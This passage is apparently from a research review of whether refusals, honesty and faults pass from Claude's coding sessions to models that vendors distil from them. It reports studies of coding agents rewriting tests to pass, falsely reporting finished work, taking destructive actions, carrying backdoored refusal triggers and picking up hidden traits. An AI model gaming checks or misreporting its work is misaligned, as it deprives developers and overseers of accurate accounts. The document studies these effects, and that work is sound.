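The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a vendor has 1,000,000 sessions, and in 2,000 of them Claude refuses a request or stops because going on would be unsafe. The filter keeps 70% of the ordinary sessions and 5% of those 2,000. That leaves 698,600 ordinary sessions and 100 with a refusal or a stop. In general, the share after filtering is

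$$s' = \frac{s\,k_r}{s\,k_r + (1-s)\,k_o}$$

where $s$ is the share before filtering, $k_r$ is the fraction of refusals and stops that the filter keeps, and $k_o$ is the fraction of ordinary sessions it keeps. Here the share falls from 0.2% to about 0.014%, or one session in 7,000. If the vendor then picked 10,000 of the remaining sessions at random for fine-tuning, it would expect to get one or two refusals, and about one time in four it would get none.

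In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any prompt that contained a certain combination of common words. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of such prompts. Student models then learned from the teachers' answers to everyday instructions, which included no examples of the planted refusal. After this training, the students refused 1.1% of the prompts with the trigger, compared with 0.75% before.

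The same method did pass on knowledge. Other teachers had trained on questions from a difficult science exam, and their students' average score on it rose from 26.3% to 31.1%, even though these students too saw only answers to everyday instructions. Exam knowledge seems to affect much of what a teacher writes, while a conditional refusal appears only when its condition is met.

Students that trained on the teachers' token probabilities, which a vendor's logs lack, refused 57.5% of the triggered prompts.

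A planted trigger is only an analogy for safety training, since real refusals depend on what a request means. A vendor's base model has also usually had its own safety training, so the student may keep its original refusals even if it learns none of Claude's.

### What harmless training does to existing refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is entirely harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats one of their tests on three newer models, one Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5, and reports a substantial rise in harmful answers from all three.

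Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these replications, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open chat models on ordinary, harmless examples, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama model had refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 everyday instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

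The type of data made a large difference. With a light form of fine-tuning on seven of the models, Cao and colleagues ran 21 trials per dataset:

| Training data | Trials in which refusals weakened |
|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 |
| Programming instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 of 21 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 of 21 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 of 21 |

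Training on programming data raised harmful compliance by a median of 15 points, less than training on general instructions did. The programming examples were short requests with short answers, not agent sessions. The three mathematics trials that weakened refusals all used the same model. Chance also matters, because changing only the random seed used in training could change the result by up to 26 points.

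To look for the cause inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, it kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

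The information that a request was harmful had thus survived the training, but its connection to a refusal had weakened. This makes a repair look feasible, since the vendor would not have to teach the model again to recognize harmful requests. But even a short round of fine-tuning on coding sessions could weaken refusals. In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within about the first 200 training examples.

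Agents show a similar effect. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless examples of an agent solving tasks with code. They then gave the models harmful coding tasks and counted how many each model carried out and how many it refused.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
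|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

A better agent will finish more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones, so the rise in completed harmful tasks doesn't by itself show a loss of safety. Greater skill could explain most of the result for GPT-4o mini, which went from completing 41% of ordinary tasks to 70% while its refusals hardly changed. Llama, however, completed exactly as many ordinary tasks after training as before, but carried out many more harmful ones and refused far fewer, so greater skill can't explain its result.

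Hahm and colleagues found that controlling the first few words of a reply can partly restore refusals. Before the training, 86% of Llama's refusals of harmful coding tasks started with "I can't". Forcing the trained model to start every reply that way cut the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 63% to 48%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 84% to 47%. Better opening phrases, found by automatic search, raised refusals considerably with very little loss on ordinary tasks. A vendor could add such a phrase through its harness without retraining the model.

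Reinforcement learning may damage safety training less than imitation does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models kept their refusals, as measured by five safety benchmarks, after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. It also cites earlier work in which other forms of reinforcement learning did erode safety. If the result holds for coding agents, Microsoft's approach with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which uses developers' requests without the logged replies, should erode a model's existing refusals less than copying Claude's steps would, though it would not give the model any of Claude's refusals.

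### Students measured against their teachers

A direct test of Anthropic's claim needs safety scores for the teacher, the base model and the student. Comparing the student's score with the base model's shows whether training on the teacher's outputs made the student safer or less safe.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, made this comparison using only harmless data. They collected 25,000 answers to medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained a Llama 3 model on them for about $12. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, instead sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small open models on its safe answers.

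| Test | Teacher | Base | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and Sun, 50 hand-written prompts | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Jahan and Sun, 5,000 generated prompts | 49% | 48% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 3.1% | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The percentages are unsafe answers, and every student gave more of them than its base model did. (The change for Zhang and colleagues' Llama student is too small to distinguish from chance.)

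The medical experiment is weak evidence that a teacher's safety training was lost in copying, because the teacher, Meditron, itself gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the hand-written prompts. That figure is also hard to reconcile with another from the same test, in which Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the prompts. The comparison between the student and its base model is sounder, since the student did worse than the base in both tests.

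Zhang and colleagues' result is more surprising because their student models trained on thousands of examples of a careful model handling harmful prompts. They suspect that the kind of answer caused the problem. In about a third of its replies, o1-mini carefully discussed a sensitive subject instead of refusing, and a small model may learn from these to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed such replies, two of the students became safer than their base models. The explanation is still tentative, but adding more of Claude's safe replies to a training set may not be enough.

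The format of the training text can affect a model's safety as much as its content. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distill larger open models into smaller "student" models from the same family. Before training, a small Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 16% of the prompts in one benchmark. This rose to 51% when the training text contained the usual markers of who is speaking, but only to 19% when it didn't. On another benchmark, a Llama student became much less safe with either format, going from 12% to 40% with the markers and to 30% without them. Vendors have to convert sessions into the student's own chat format, which includes these markers and was the riskier choice in these experiments.

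Some kinds of safety survive copying better than refusals do. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), students of reasoning models produced toxic text in response to 20.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 17.7% for ordinary chat models. In one privacy test, the students leaked data 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. But they agreed with stereotypes about twice as often, so a single safety score would hide changes in opposite directions.

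A stronger teacher model doesn't guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a gap in safety remained between teachers and the students trained on their reasoning about safety, and that the size of this gap did not simply follow the teacher's size or ability.

### Limits that depend on the task

Refusing an openly harmful request is relatively simple because the harm is clear from the request. The limits on what a model should do during a task depend on the situation. One project may have a live payment key to protect, while another may have a customer database or a branch of code that other teams rely on.

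Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this makes safe behaviour inherently harder to copy. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 worked on customer records in a simulated web browser. As the safe teacher, it had rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address and not saving personal information without telling them. As the unsafe teacher, it did the same tasks without the rules. A small Llama model then learned to imitate one of the two teachers.

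| Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but it copied the safe teacher much less accurately on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues also prove that, for a simple class of control problems and under technical conditions, the best safe strategy can change far more sharply from one task to the next than the best strategy that ignores safety. A learner therefore has to see more tasks before it can predict what the safe teacher would do.

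The errors in this experiment measure how far the student's output was from the teacher's, not how often the student broke rules. A student that warned the user in different words would presumably score worse without being less safe. The student also had only one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one might generalise better.

### A limit that students learned from actions

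The best evidence on the other side comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one task, the small model goes through a queue of ten files that the cloud model has asked it to delete. It should skip any file under a legal hold or ask the user about it.

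Tian and colleagues found that a correct decision could make a later wrong one more likely. For example, if the small model rightly deletes a file in the queue whose legal hold has been lifted, it becomes more likely to delete a later file whose hold is still in force. All 13 models they tested had this weakness to some degree. In the worst case, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%.

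They then trained 11 of the models on the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which rarely makes this mistake. Every training queue contained both a restricted item and a similar one whose restriction had been lifted, so Qwen's decisions always showed the distinction that the models had gotten wrong. After this training, the models avoided violations in at least 99.9% of new runs and refused no more of the permitted requests than before.

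For three of the students, Tian and colleagues repeated the training with nothing but the teacher's sequence of actions, once with the safe teacher and once with Nemotron. In a separate trial, they used the full method but left the item with the lifted restriction out of the training queues. The table gives the share of runs without a violation:

| Student | Before training | Safe teacher's actions | Nemotron's actions | Full method without the contrast |
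|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100% | 36.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100% | 36.5% | 97.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.8% | 100% | 38.5% | 42.1% |

The students learned the limit from the safe teacher's actions alone, without written reasoning. This is encouraging for training on Claude's sessions, where the reasoning is usually missing too, and it is evidence against the idea that imitation always removes caution. Students of the affected teacher broke the rule in most runs and ended up far less safe than they had started, so the teacher's behaviour mattered.

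But a vendor's logs are unlikely to be this well suited to the purpose. Tian and colleagues put the difficult decision into every training queue, whereas a million coding sessions might contain a live key next to a test key only a few times. Training without the contrasting item made the Granite model much worse. The test tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. On two new types of task, the full method still worked for most of the students but failed for two of them.

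### Transferring refusals on purpose

A developer that sets out to make a model safer can do so with very little data. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used only 100 harmful prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing.
2. Add that direction to a copy of the model. The copy now refuses nearly everything, and serves as the teacher.
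3. Find the 50 tokens that the teacher favours most strongly compared with the original model. These tend to be the words with which refusals are made.
4. Let the original model answer the harmful prompts, and move its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

The last step uses the same kind of loss described earlier for Composer 2.5's hinted teacher, but sums it over 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. This leaves the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. Across seven safety benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while its average score on general tests barely changed, from 68.9% to 69.2%. The unsafe-answer rate fell less for two Llama models, in one case only from 3.75% to 3.54%.

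*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a transfer of safety between different models. The student writes its own answers to safety prompts, and a teacher with thorough safety training supervises every token. Without ordinary instructions in the training mix, one student's general ability fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, and it became less resistant to attacks.

Neither method would work on a log of Claude's sessions, because both need a teacher that can grade the student's own answers token by token. But a vendor could apply SafeSteer to its own model after training it on coding sessions, using the model itself as the teacher. Li and colleagues started from models with intact safety training, so it is unknown how well the method would restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. Cao and colleagues found with probes that the fine-tuned models still separated harmful requests from harmless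 ones, which gives some reason for optimism.

A vendor that trains on Claude's sessions and does no other safety work should expect a model less safe than Claude, and quite possibly less safe than the vendor's own base model. If the vendor adds safety training, the model's safety depends mainly on how good that training is.

### Grok 4.5's safety scores

Grok 4.5 is the nearest thing to a real test, since it trained on a large amount of Cursor data that probably included sessions answered by Claude or GPT. SpaceXAI reports low rates of harmful behaviour in the model card:

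| Test | Result for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in six languages | Complied with 1.1% |
| Harmful requests with attempts to get round its safeguards | Complied with 0.73% |
| Dangerous biology and chemistry requests | Refused 97.9% and 96.7% |
| Harmful hacking tasks (HackerBench) | Apparently complied with 7.8% |

These scores can't show whether safety training survives copying, because SpaceXAI did its own safety training on Grok, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company also uses system prompts and can add filters that screen requests. This later work could have restored any refusals that the Cursor data weakened, and the scores would look much the same if Grok had picked up some caution from Claude. The card has no results from before the Cursor data or before the safety training, and most of the safety tests are SpaceXAI's own.

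CyberGym, another cyber test in the card, measures whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused every task. The gap is weak evidence that Grok did not inherit Claude's caution, because SpaceXAI ran Grok without its standard safeguards to measure its ability. Claude's refusals may also have come from filters that Anthropic runs around it rather than from its training, and only the training could have left a trace in Cursor's logs.

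The card also includes a test of honest reporting, which Claude showed in step 12 of the payment session. The test checks whether an agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. Grok 4.5 scored 84% for honesty, GPT-5.5 scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59%. If these figures are right, Grok probably didn't learn its honesty by imitating Claude or GPT, since it scored much higher than both. SpaceXAI's own training is a more likely source, though the company also designed the test and may have trained Grok on similar tasks.

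## Whether a teacher's faults pass to the student

A student that copied Claude perfectly would also copy a good deal of false reporting, judging by SpaceXAI's honesty test. Some of a teacher's faults are *visible*, meaning that someone who checked the log carefully could find them. Examples include falsely reporting that work is finished, altering a test so that it passes, and working around a restriction. Other faults are *hidden traits*, which can pass to a student through data that shows no sign of them.

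In experiments so far, visible faults pass easily between unrelated models. Hidden traits pass much more strongly when the teacher and student share a base model, though some have also passed between unrelated models.

### How cheating gets past the filter

Suppose in step 8 of the payment session Claude had kept its bad edit and changed the refund test to expect 111 cents. The whole suite would pass, and Claude would report that everything works. A developer who read only the report might accept the change. A filter based on passing tests or user acceptance would keep the session as a success, and fine-tuning on it would teach the student to rewrite failing tests.

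Such a filter can even concentrate the cheating. If a teacher passes a share $h$ of its tasks honestly and a share $c$ by cheating, the share of cheats among the sessions that survive is

$$q = \frac{c}{c+h}$$

The filter removes honest failures but keeps every cheat that passes. In an invented example, if 90% of sessions on easy tasks pass honestly and 1% pass by cheating, then $q$, the share of kept sessions that cheat, is 1.1%. If 30% of sessions on hard tasks pass honestly and 3% pass by cheating, $q$ is 9%.

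False reports are common, and they get through in much the same way. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the SWE-chat collection against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. These are largely Claude's reports, since Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that name a model, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

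Many of the false claims came with real work and passing tests. In one session the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. In another, it tested a plugin against a mock client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The user tried it and it hung. (Some of the errors were much less serious, such as a wrong count of to-do files.)

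Developers object to some of these faults. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. The worst cases included unauthorised destructive commands. A vendor could use these objections to find bad sessions, but not to find faults that the developer never noticed.

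OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged such faults in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on its subagents' claims without checking them.

### A student that learned from 1.2% cheats

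*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a vendor's situation. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine some numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers, or by rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. Because the puzzle has an exact solution, Khalifa and colleagues could tell which passes came from solving it.

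Researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Cheats made up about 1.2% of the filtered set, or roughly 190 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the set and trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

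The students hardly cheated on the puzzles right after fine-tuning, but they began to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned first, it ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved more puzzles honestly than under any other remedy they tried. This is strong evidence that the 190 examples caused the cheating.

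Other students cheated less. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. But one of these, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80% in a separate trial with a smaller training set in which at least 5% of the examples were cheats.

The student may also have copied its teacher's particular way of cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always overrode the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead. This is only a hint, because the two Qwen models differ in size.

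A vendor that trains a model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning follows the same order. A test between the two stages could miss the problem.

### How far cheating spreads

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark. Each model saw up to three test cases, and a monitor model looked for solutions that simply hardcoded the expected answers. The table gives the share of such cheats among the solutions that passed the visible tests:

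| Student | Before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | near zero | 17% |

Hardcoding answers is a different trick from overriding a test, so the students apparently learned something more general than one exploit. The rates were lower on a harder set of problems. The monitor's agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also learns to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, so o4-mini's examples may not explain its result.

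There is evidence that faults learned in programming can spread beyond it. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the general effect in an open environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Models that learned to exploit their rewards became more misaligned on other tests. In both studies, the models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning rather than by copying a teacher.

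The spread also depends on how the model interprets the cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed (*inoculation prompting*) reduced the wider misalignment. A vendor could add such an instruction to suspect sessions, but Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting hurt honest performance early in training, while removing the cheats did not.

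None of these experiments trained a student on false work reports. A student should learn to produce these by imitation too, since it learns to reproduce the text of the reports, but how far the behavior would spread is unknown.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of transfer, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers, and discarded any answer containing anything but numbers. They then trained a student from the same base model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. The student became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

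The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a small Qwen model, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). But when Qwen trained on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect nearly vanished. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student need to share a base model.

They supported this with a mathematical argument, which a simplified version can convey. Let the base model have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that made it love owls. The teacher's outputs on any set of prompts then differ from the base model's by about $J\delta$. The matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If training minimises the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, one small step from $\theta_0$ moves the student by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is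 the step size. Therefore

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same base, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change $\delta$, whatever the prompts are about. The training data can even be just numbers, as long as $\delta$ affects them. If the student starts from an unrelated base, its parameters play different roles, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to pick up a preference for owls.

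Later work found the same effect for traits that matter more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector to a Qwen model's internal activity to make it cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game, then had it generate 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these numbers from the same base model tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students.

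The students in the chess experiment trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which a vendor's logs don't contain. Some other traits passed to students through sampled text alone, but this could take far more data. Passing on a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name took 90,000 sequences with probabilities and 4.5 million without them.

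### Where the shared-base condition stands

As of late 2026, the condition is no longer a strict rule, but the effect is still much stronger when the condition is met, at least when the student trains on text.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested it systematically on small open models. They varied the starting weights, the training data, the size and the architecture, and measured how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal became in the student. The table counts the students that scored higher than every control, and gives their median increase:

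| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results were statistically significant, so transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share a base model. In the Pythia models, though, the typical effect was over forty times as large when teacher and student were the same model.

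The advantage of a shared base disappeared when the teacher graded the student's own text token by token. Logs of old sessions can't provide such grades. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that misalignment passes from teacher to student through this kind of grading, so a vendor that used a live teacher to grade would face a greater risk than one with only old logs.

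Why the base matters is still under study. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student picks up a direction in the teacher's internal activity, parts of which are specific to the model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect also occurs without LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which attributes the effect to LoRA. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. A vendor that trains on millions of sessions therefore can't rely on full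 fine-tuning to prevent transfer. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

The most serious challenge to the condition comes from ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemma 3 to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday instructions. They removed answers that matched any of about a hundred patterns related to the target, and then those in which a language model detected any positive sentiment towards it. After training on the remaining answers, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan as its favourite in 74% of answers and Qwen3-14B did so in 96%, while students of a neutral teacher never did. GPT-4.1 also picked up preferences from Gemma's answers, and having another model paraphrase every answer did not reliably prevent the transfer.

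Follow-up work that Feng and colleagues cite found very faint traces of the preference in these answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. This kind of transfer therefore falls between a visible fault and a hidden trait. It was also stronger for open-ended prompts. With 5,000 of them, the target's mention rate rose above 50%, but it stayed below 20% with the same number of moderately open prompts. A request to fix a failing test leaves less room to express a preference than a request for a story, but an agent can still express one in its messages and design choices.

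### A teacher that preferred to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, applied the idea to agents. They first published the study in April 2026 and revised it substantially in November, withdrawing some of its earlier claims. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 deletion tasks, so that it prefers destructive actions.
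2. Have this teacher write 400 short plans for 60 safe tasks, such as recording the result of a load test.
3. Remove every plan that contains an explicit deletion keyword. This left an average of 145 plans.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Llama model on those plans.
5. Give the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as a report of unusual login activity on an account, and record whether its first action is destructive.

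Dang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials per configuration, spread over three training runs. They also made two kinds of control student, one taught by a teacher trained on random harmless tasks and the other by a *format-matched* teacher, trained on tasks with reversible actions in the same format as the deletion tasks. In a second test, the tools actually ran and the agent could investigate before acting.

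| Model | Destructive first action, single step | Destructive first action, tools running | Episodes ending in destruction, tools running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 8B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |

The controls explain part of the single-step result. The teachers wrote plans of about ten words and usually made one tool call, while the untrained model wrote about 65 words and made three or four. A student of any of these teachers learns to act immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. When the students could investigate first, the controls' rate of destructive first actions fell almost to the baseline, but the biased teacher's student stayed 20 points above the format-matched control, and that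 gap is the best estimate of the hidden transfer.

The estimate is rough, because the three training runs gave very different results in the single-step test (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%). Larger models also inherited the preference. A student with 14 billion parameters acted destructively in 33.1% of trials, against a baseline of 3.8%, and one with 32 billion did so in 22.8%, against a baseline of 6.6%.

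Dang and colleagues looked for signs of the preference in the plans that survived the filter. A language model auditor flagged one more plan, but removing it did not reduce the transfer. The surviving plans contained less consequential actions than the format-matched teacher's plans, so a student that copied only these choices should have become more cautious than the control. Dang and colleagues don't know what carried the preference.

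The filter might have passed on the preference, because it left plans for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 tasks in the three runs, and which tasks remained could reveal something about the teacher. But the larger models still passed on the preference even though the filter kept most of their plans.

The students mostly respected explicit prohibitions. In tasks with an explicit legal hold on an account, they acted destructively in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every configuration. Their default behavior in the absence of instructions did change. In the payment session, nobody tells Claude to leave the live key alone, so its restraint there is the kind that could weaken in a student.

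### Refusals weakened by degrees

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how the damage to a student grows with the damage to its teacher. They found a direction in the teacher model's internal activity associated with refusing, and suppressed it by five different amounts. Each weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They trained a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts.

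They gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer ratio:

$$\tau = \frac{S_\alpha - S_0}{T_\alpha - T_0}$$

Here $T_\alpha$ is the share of harmful requests that the weakened teacher complied with, $T_0$ is the same share for the normal teacher, and $S_\alpha$ and $S_0$ are the shares for their students. If $\tau$ is 0, none of the damage reached the student, and if it is 1, all of it did.

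| Suppression | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | $\tau$, Llama 2 | $\tau$, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The weakest setting, 0.05, changed the teachers too little to give a reliable ratio. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while the Qwen student got worse step by step. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, but it can't explain these results, because the control students complied with only 2% and 6% of harmful requests.

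The training answers may have contained some sign of the damage. König and colleagues used harmless prompts, but a teacher that can't refuse may also give fewer warnings in its harmless answers, and a student could learn that by ordinary imitation. They also didn't test whether suppressing a random direction would have a similar effect. Every teacher and student shared a base model, so the ratios should not be applied to a vendor that trains a different base model on Claude's answers.

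### What Claude's and GPT's sessions would carry

Vendors generally train bases such as Kimi that are unrelated to Claude or GPT. Even if Moonshot distilled Claude, that would have given Kimi some of Claude's behaviour without giving it Claude's parameters. Sessions from Claude should therefore carry visible faults into Composer or a similar model more readily than hidden ones. Experiments with unrelated teachers and students allow a rough check:

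| Teacher and student | What passed, or failed to | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to Qwen2.5-7B (Khalifa and colleagues) | Overriding tests, visible in the data | 96% | Near zero without the cheats |
| Qwen to Nemotron (Dubiński and colleagues) | Skill at counting letters, hidden | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B (Dang and colleagues) | Destructive first action, hidden | 25.5% | 16.2% |
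| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B (Dang and colleagues) | Preference for one shell command, hidden | 45% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 to Llama 3.1 8B (Draganov and colleagues) | Love of Reagan, faint traces | 74% | 0% |

The letter-counting result supports the inference well. A Qwen student of the same teacher model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, so the skill could pass through that kind of data, but Nemotron did not pick it up. The destructive preference rose by 9.3 points in Qwen. However, a harmless teacher's plans raised it by 15.2 points in a Llama student on the same single-step test, so the style of the plans could account for all of Qwen's increase. One of the three Qwen students also finished below the baseline.

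The shell-command result suggests the opposite, but it comes from an early version of the experiment with only 20 tasks. Dang and colleagues treat it as a sign that an effect exists rather than a measure of its size. Together with Draganov and colleagues' results, it rules out the idea that building the student on an unrelated base model blocks everything a filter misses.

Other evidence on visible faults agrees with the first row. Tian and colleagues found that Qwen and Granite students trained on a Nemotron model's careless deletions became more careless. A vendor that trains on Claude's sessions should therefore worry most about faults an attentive reader could find in them, such as altered tests, unsupported claims of success and ignored instructions.

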